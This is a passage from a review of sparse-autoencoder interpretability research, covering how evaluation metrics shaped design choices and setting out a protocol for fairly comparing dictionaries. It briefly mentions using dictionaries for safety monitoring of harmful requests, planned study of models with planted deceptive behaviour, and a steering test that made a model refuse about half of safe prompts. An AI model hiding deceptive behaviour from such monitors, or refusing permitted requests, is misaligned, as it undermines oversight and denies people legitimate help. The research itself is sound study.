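Later projects have chosen architectures partly for small measured gains. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called JumpReLU a "mild improvement". *Gemma Scope* adopted it, citing its slight lead on the frontier and its variable number of active latents per token. The project trained more than 400 SAEs for its main release, and over 2,000 counting different sparsity levels, using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Many studies in earlier sections used these dictionaries. In 2026, He and colleagues chose JumpReLU for Qwen3, citing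 the same slight lead and Gemma Scope's strong results. *Llama Scope* had chosen TopK in 2024, also partly for its performance on the frontier.

These papers explain their design choices and document the frontier's influence on them. The papers alone don't show what researchers would have built if another metric had been standard. JumpReLU SAEs also take less compute to train than Gated or TopK SAEs, which might have been reason enough to choose them.

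### One comparison with two answers

Different metrics can lead to different conclusions about the same dictionaries. Gemma Scope tested whether dictionaries trained on a base model also work on the version later trained as a chat assistant. It had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 answers, then reconstructed that model's activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and with dictionaries trained on the chat model.

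The base-model dictionaries were almost as good when measured by delta loss, but the gap was larger when measured by FVU. *Gemma Scope* presents the delta loss result in its main text, under a heading that says the dictionaries transfer, and leaves the FVU result to an appendix. It suggests that chat training may add features that hardly affect next-token prediction, in which case missing them would barely change the delta loss.

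On users' own prompts, base-model dictionaries sometimes even lowered the loss. The researchers' explanation is that chat training teaches a model to write good answers, not to predict what users will type. Delta loss is therefore a particularly poor measure of how well a dictionary describes how a chat model processes a request.

That matters for safety monitoring. In the later work on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues suspected that their dictionaries lacked chat-specific features, and training them further on conversations, as described earlier, improved detection. This doesn't contradict the *Gemma Scope* comparison, because neither set of dictionaries in that comparison had been trained on such conversations. But it shows that a small delta loss was weak evidence that the dictionaries were good enough for chat.

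Smith and colleagues found another disagreement between metrics when they reset some latents before the extra training. The resulting dictionaries were better at detecting harmful requests than the original chat dictionaries but scored lower on autointerp, so a team that used only autointerp would have rejected them.

### What the 2026 papers kept

He and colleagues evaluated their Qwen3 dictionaries with delta loss and a measure of variance, much as the Gemma Scope team had done with theirs. They knew of broader tests, since they cite SAEBench and AxBench, but they left automated descriptions of latents to future work.

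Their one practical test was to make the models refuse requests. They picked a latent that was active in a sample refusal and added its direction to the model's activations. On the XSTest test set, Qwen3-4B's refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% for unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% for safe ones. Both increases count as success because the aim was to produce refusals whether or not a request was harmful, but a developer wouldn't want an assistant that refuses half of all safe requests.

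The comparisons were easy to beat. Steering with a random latent cut refusals of the unsafe prompts to 2%, so it seems to have disrupted the model. He and colleagues took their method of choosing a layer from the 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, but they report no results from steering with such a direction. The test shows that the latent can produce refusals, but not that a dictionary is needed to produce them.

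Jin and colleagues tested their dictionaries more broadly. Their penalty is computed from each latent's activations over a batch of texts. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in four texts. If one latent represents it every time, the Euclidean length of its vector of activations is √4 = 2. If two latents cover two texts each, their lengths add up to √2 + √2 ≈ 2.83. L0 and the sum of the activations are the same in both cases, so the usual penalties don't discourage the split, but a penalty on these lengths does. To avoid merging unrelated concepts, the method pairs each latent with the one most similar in direction and multiplies the penalty by the square of that similarity.

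Compared with a plain BatchTopK SAE, the penalty reduced absorption and splitting, and it remained effective in two larger models with 8 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues also report the best result on "composition", the average similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour's. That result is weaker evidence because the penalty contains the square of the same similarity, so training directly lowers a quantity that the paper then reports as a sign of quality, as with L0 in 2024. The absorption result is better evidence because the absorption score isn't part of the training loss.

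Researchers still use reconstruction to decide which dictionaries count as candidates. Jin and colleagues tried five strengths for their penalty and chose the largest that didn't harm reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and splitting than their dictionary, but they excluded it from the ranking because it reconstructed less well, and called their method the best among those that preserve reconstruction.

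Requiring a minimum level of reconstruction is reasonable, but the requirement here is no measurable loss, and there is no evidence from practical tasks that users need reconstruction that good. Someone willing to accept slightly worse reconstruction for fewer gaps would choose the Matryoshka SAE based on the same results.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in a post that their team at Google DeepMind was giving lower priority to fundamental SAE research for now. Seven of the eight people who signed the post advising this change had helped set the earlier research direction through their work on the Gated SAE paper.

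Smith and colleagues said that their failure to beat a linear probe at detecting harmful requests contributed to the decision, but would not have been enough on its own. Other groups had reported negative results on probing, unlearning and steering. Most of the successes with a clear comparison involved narrow tasks, such as recognising a type of search pattern used in programming. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods, and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in SAEs.

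They still expected SAEs to help with exploring unexplained behaviour and finding faults in datasets, and said they might return to the research if someone made progress on the main problems. In the meantime, they planned to study models with planted deceptive behaviour, models that reason at length before answering, and how further training changes a model.

They advised researchers who continued this work to spend much less effort on small gains in the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They recommended finding the cause of a known flaw, changing the design and checking whether the flaw had shrunk. Their example of success was the Matryoshka SAE, which greatly reduced absorption and composite latents with a fairly small change to the training loss. They also saw value in reducing the compute dictionaries need, even if quality fell somewhat.

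The *C²R* paper follows this pattern closely, but this is only a resemblance, since absorption had been a recognised problem since 2024 and Jin and colleagues trace their work to research on it. The Qwen3 release, which came after the advice, still used the older way of evaluating dictionaries.

Google also kept releasing dictionaries. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, as a set of SAEs and transcoders for the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release is consistent with the March announcement, which lowered the priority of research on improving SAEs but kept SAEs as a tool.

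### The case for continuing

Peng, Movva and colleagues give the most direct answer to the negative results, arguing, as described earlier, that most of them concern concepts someone had already named. On this view, DeepMind's harmful-request experiment provides little evidence about the value of dictionaries for discovery. Smith and colleagues partly agree, since they list generating hypotheses about text among the promising uses.

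Jin and colleagues give a different reason to continue. They argue that absorption and splitting make latents unreliable for important tasks, and that both result from a training objective that considers one text at a time. If they are right, some of the disappointing results may come from a fault that better training can fix. Smith and colleagues had conceded that it is extremely hard to tell fixable problems from fundamental ones, so the two groups disagree mainly about how likely a fix is to make dictionaries useful.

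The results in *C²R* don't settle that disagreement. Its practical tests are SCR and TPP, which Chanin found unreliable, and they compare SAEs only with other SAEs. A stronger test would repeat the harmful-request experiment with the new dictionaries. If reducing absorption closed much of the remaining gap to the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, that would support further work on it.

He et al. make a more practical case. Training dictionaries is expensive, so a public set lets other researchers study models they couldn't otherwise afford to examine. They also argue that interpretable latents have now appeared in several model families, which suggests that the method isn't limited to one. This is a good reason to share dictionaries even if SAEs don't beat every simpler method. But people who reuse a public dictionary inherit the choices behind it, including an L0 and a design that its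 makers selected largely by reconstruction.

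## How two groups' dictionaries can be compared

When two groups each claim to have the better dictionary, their published scores rarely settle the question, because the groups usually worked under different conditions. For example, these are the dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B from He and colleagues and from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection that covers seven Qwen models:

| | *Qwen-Scope* | He and colleagues |
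|---|---|---|
| Version of the model | Base | Chat |
| Design | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Number of latents | 32,000 | 16,000 and 65,000 |
| L0 | 50 and 100 | 80 and 160 |
| Training text | Qwen3's private pretraining data | FineWeb-Edu, a public dataset |

Both sets cover the residual stream at every layer, but any row of the table could explain a difference in their scores. An independent scorer could make a fairer comparison as follows:

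1. The scorer and both groups agree in writing on the intended use, the metric that will decide the result and the number of runs.
2. Each group trains dictionaries for the same model, layer and site at several values of L0, using several seeds, along with frozen controls.
3. The scorer runs the same tests on all of them, with the same text, settings and software.
4. The scorer checks each gap against the noise, the controls and a linear probe.
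5. The scorer publishes every score, including those that didn't decide the result.

Anyone comparing dictionary designs also has to keep the training conditions equal, because one dictionary might be better only because it was trained for longer. Someone choosing a finished dictionary to use can skip this control, because they don't need to know why one is better.

### The same activations and text

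Two groups' dictionaries can be compared only if they reconstruct the same activations, so the model, layer and site must match. The base and chat versions of a model count as different models.

The evaluation text should favour neither group. He et al. tested their dictionaries on text from the same source as their training data, which is reasonable for checking their own work. In a comparison, that choice would favour them over a group that had trained on text from a different source. The scorer can use a third source, or report results on each group's source separately.

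Groups also scale activations differently before training. If one group multiplies them by 10, its mean squared error is 100 times larger for an equally good reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this in SAEBench by building the scaling factor into the finished dictionary's weights, so the dictionary works on the original activations.

Explained variance can change when each token's activation vector is scaled separately, but not when all of them are scaled by the same factor. OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries centre and normalise every token's activation vector. For one of these dictionaries, Delisle and Tan measured the share of variance left unexplained, both in total and outside the dominant direction. The share outside that direction was 10.9 times the total share in the original activations, but only 1.03 times after normalisation. The scorer should therefore prepare the activations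 as each dictionary expects, convert the reconstructions back to the model's own scale and measure the errors there. Converting back may require extra numbers for each token, such as the original length of its activation vector, and the scorer should report these as information that bypassed the latents.

Even then, the strengths of latents may not be comparable between dictionaries. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a model that plays Othello, ran each dictionary on activations prepared the same way as in that dictionary's training. It cautions that the latents of the two dictionary families were therefore not on the same input scale.

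Both groups' dictionaries should also be scored under the same rule for excluding tokens. SAEBench leaves out padding and the markers for the start and end of a text because some dictionaries never trained on them. *Qwen-Scope* reports removing extremely large activations before training but doesn't state the cutoff. Such exclusions can change what an explained-variance score means even when they affect fewer than 1% of tokens. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the typical size, each of which removed about 0.8% of activations in the layers they tested. With those activations included, the unexplained share of variance outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the total unexplained share. Without them, it was about 1.03 times.

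### Width, training and L0

To compare designs, the groups also need to use the same number of latents and the same training text, in the same order. Similar scores don't make up for unequal training, because Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with similar scores can still share few latents. Training methods matter too, since an improved method reversed the absorption result that Karvonen and colleagues first reported for ReLU SAEs.

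L0 is especially easy to mismatch. In *From States to Dynamics*, eight designs trained with default settings had L0 values from 32.5 to 1,808, so the researchers had to retune them to a common level before comparing them. This is why SAEBench's developers recommend a sweep of L0 from 20 to 200, with directly comparable baselines. A lead at several L0 levels is also less likely to be noise than a lead at one.

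TopK designs let researchers set L0 directly, but designs with a sparsity penalty often miss their target L0. For two of those designs, *SynthSAEBench* used a controller that adjusts the penalty during training until L0 reaches the chosen value. If the dictionaries are already trained, the scorer can interpolate between scores at nearby L0 values. For example, if one group's dictionary has an L0 of 80 and the other group's dictionaries score 0.78 at an L0 of 60 and 0.80 at 100, the first dictionary's score should be compared with about 0.79.

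Public collections often don't allow a full sweep. *Qwen-Scope* offers at most two values of L0 per model. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it offers dictionaries with 32,000 latents at an L0 of 50 and 128,000 latents at an L0 of 100, so comparing them can't separate the effect of width from that of sparsity.

### The minimal protocol

Korznikov and colleagues recommend a short protocol for anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a new design has learned meaningful features:

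1. Train all three frozen controls alongside the new dictionary, with the same data and settings. Draw the fully frozen decoder's directions to match the spread of real activations, and draw the starting directions for the other two controls evenly from the whole space.
2. Score the dictionary and the controls on every metric used in the argument.
3. Use several seeds where possible, to confirm that the gaps are stable.
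4. Read the gaps one metric at a time, without combining them into a single pass or fail.

The scorer should also check that the controls trained properly. In one layer that Korznikov and colleagues tested, the frozen-decoder JumpReLU SAE with the recommended starting directions explained none of the variance, and its probing accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. With evenly drawn starting directions, the same control reached 0.69. Beating only the failed version would not have shown that a new design was any good, so the scorer should compare new designs with the best control.

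Several seeds matter because some scores can vary noticeably from run to run. In the same results, the standard deviation across three seeds was at most 0.001 for explained variance but as high as 0.046 for single-latent probing. If both designs had a standard deviation of 0.046, their three-run averages would have to differ by about 0.10 for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance.

Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Two designs with three controls each, at five values of L0 and with three seeds, would need 120 training runs, or 1,440 hours. Korznikov and colleagues saved time by using one seed for most of their sweep and three seeds at an L0 of 160. Doing the same here would take 56 runs, or 672 hours. Scoring is faster. Running all of SAEBench on a dictionary with 16,000 latents takes about 110 minutes on a consumer graphics card,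 after a one-time set-up of about two and a half hours.

### Dictionaries for different models

If the dictionaries come from different models, their raw scores aren't comparable. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate this with trained and random copies of Pythia-1B. A probe on the activations was 94% accurate for the trained copy and 84% for the random one, so a dictionary that scored 80% would be 14 points below the achievable level for the trained copy but only 4 points below it for the random one.

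One partial solution is to measure how far each dictionary gets from its own control towards a linear probe on its own model:

share of gap closed = (D − C) / (P − C)

where D, C and P are the accuracies of the dictionary, the best frozen control and the probe. Suppose these are 0.78, 0.70 and 0.90 for one model and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.85 for another. The first dictionary has the higher accuracy but closes 40% of its gap, while the second closes 60%. This suggests that the second was more successful on its own model, though the concepts may simply have been easier to isolate there.

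A better test of the designs is for both groups to train dictionaries on the same open model. Another option is to use a task about text rather than about the model, such as finding unusual patterns in a collection of documents. Each model and its dictionary then count as one tool, and the scorer can compare what people find with each.

### Public and private dictionaries

An outsider can check the most when the model, dictionary and training text are all public, because they can then rescore the dictionary and train controls on the same data. According to He and colleagues, *Llama Scope* has open training data. They also used public text, and in June 2026 they promised to release their weights and code in the following months.

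Some public dictionaries were trained on private text. He et al. put Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and *Qwen-Scope* in this group. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a download page for part of Gemma Scope 2, explains how to load the dictionaries with a standard library. An outsider can rescore them but can't train an exactly matching control. The closest substitute is to train the same design and its controls on public text, which tests the design but not the released dictionary.

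If a group keeps its dictionary private but the model is public, an outsider can choose new texts, compute the model's activations on them, and ask the group for the latents and reconstructions. These are enough to measure reconstruction quality and probing performance. The outsider can also check that the results come from one fixed dictionary, because every reconstruction must be a weighted sum of the same directions. But with enough tokens the outsider could work out those directions, so a group that wants to keep them secret may agree to return only the latents.

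Dictionaries for closed models are the hardest to check. Anthropic has trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI on GPT-4, and neither company appears to have released them. Even with the dictionaries, outsiders couldn't compute the models' activations. Outsiders can check whether a company reports controls, repeat runs and its treatment of special tokens, but they have to trust the scores. An auditor with internal access could run the full procedure.

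### A worked comparison

Suppose groups A and B have each trained a dictionary for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, with the same width and training text and an L0 of 80. All the scores in this table are invented:

| | A | B | A's best control | B's best control | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.74 | – |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.785 | 0.780 | 0.880 |
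| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 | – |

The scorer first checks whether rerunning the tests could reverse the gaps. Chanin measured a minimum reliable difference of 0.008 for probing. He didn't audit absorption or give a figure for explained variance, so this example assumes the scorer measures minimums of 0.05 for absorption and 0.002 for explained variance. B's lead of 0.15 on absorption and A's lead of 0.03 on explained variance are both well above those minimums.

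B's lead of 0.015 on probing is less certain. Chanin warns that the noise can differ by a factor of two between dictionaries, and the lead would fall just short of a doubled threshold of 0.016. The scorer runs the probing test five times on each dictionary, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006 even with doubled noise. If the average gap is still 0.015, B's dictionary does better on this test.

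That doesn't yet show that B's design is better. Suppose each group trains two more dictionaries with new seeds, the average gaps stay the same, and the standard deviation between training runs is 0.008 for probing, 0.001 for explained variance and 0.03 for absorption. With three runs per group, the averages must differ by about 0.018, 0.002 and 0.07 for seed variation to be an unlikely explanation. B's leads on explained variance and absorption are large enough, but its lead on probing isn't, so a new dictionary made with B's design might probe no better than one made with A's.

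A leads B by 0.03 in variance explained, and A's control leads B's control by the same amount. A's lead therefore probably comes from something its dictionary shares with its restricted control, such as how it selects active latents, and isn't evidence that A learned better directions. If the controls vary between runs as much as the dictionaries do, B's design clearly beats its control on probing and absorption, but A's design isn't distinguishable from its control on either.

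The linear probe scores 0.880, well above both dictionaries, so it remains the better choice for detecting a concept with labelled examples.

The scorer can conclude that A's design reconstructs better at this L0, that B's design has less absorption on the first-letter task, and that B's dictionary is better for probing with five latents. If the ranking changes at an L0 of 40 or 160, the conclusion has to specify the L0. None of these results shows which dictionary would help an auditor more, since no auditing trial has yet linked these scores to success.

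### How weighting changes the winner

Suppose a funder insists on a single winner. The scorer converts each metric to a scale from 0 to 1, with original ranges of 0.70 to 0.90 for explained variance, 0.75 to 0.85 for probing, and 0.50 down to 0 for absorption. A then scores 0.65 on explained variance, 0.50 on probing and 0.50 on absorption, and B scores 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80.

| Weights (reconstruction, probing, absorption) | A | B |
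|---|---|---|
| 70%, 15%, 15% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 0.53 | 0.68 |

The first weighting suits someone who wants to run the model on the dictionary's reconstructions, and the second suits someone who wants to read individual latents. Both are reasonable, but a different dictionary scores higher under each. If the groups saw the scores before choosing the weights, each could honestly defend the weighting that favoured its own dictionary.

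Requiring a minimum score instead has the same problem. If we choose the dictionary with the least absorption among those that explain at least 78% of the variance, B wins. Raising the minimum to 82% excludes B, so A wins.

The two groups and whoever scores their dictionaries need to agree first on what the dictionaries will be used for, then on a metric that suits that use. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) presents Gemma Scope 2 as a way to study jailbreaks and differences between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. A scorer comparing it with a rival for that purpose should use a task involving one of those problems, even if running all of SAEBench would be easier.

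### Who should run the comparison

Each group should train its own dictionaries, because a rival or an outsider may choose settings that don't suit the group's design. Someone else should score them, ideally a person or organisation with no design in the comparison.

The people who design dictionaries sometimes also help write the benchmarks that score them. Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda helped write both the SAEBench paper and the paper that introduced the Matryoshka SAE, the design that did best on SAEBench. This overlap isn't evidence of bias, and they published the code and the scores of more than 200 dictionaries, which makes their work easy to check. Chanin, who also helped write the SAEBench paper, reran nine of the published scores for a Gemma Scope dictionary. Eight matched to within 0.012, and the ninth, for spurious correlation removal, was 0.042 lower.

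A scorer also needs to record the exact settings and software. When Chanin used a smaller version of the benchmark to save time, the same dictionary's score for spurious correlation removal fell from 0.287 to 0.208. He also had to patch the RAVEL test so it would run with a newer version of a standard library.

A public benchmark can also become a training target. Karvonen and colleagues list tuning training settings among the uses of SAEBench, and Chanin describes good metrics as targets for the field to "hill-climb on". This works if a higher score reliably means a better dictionary. Otherwise, Chanin warns, researchers put effort into changes that only look better on a noisy test. For example, a group that repeatedly tuned its training to lower absorption on SAEBench could end up with clean latents for the 26 first letters, while its latents for other features still failed to fire in some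 cases where they should.

As one safeguard, the scorer could keep some tests hidden until the groups have submitted their dictionaries. These could measure absorption on other pairs of general and specific concepts, such as "Asia" and "India" or "mammal" and "pig". The scorer could then publish the tests so that others can check the results, but the next comparison would need new pairs. If a dictionary does much better than its rival on the public test but not on the hidden one, its developers probably tuned it to the benchmark.
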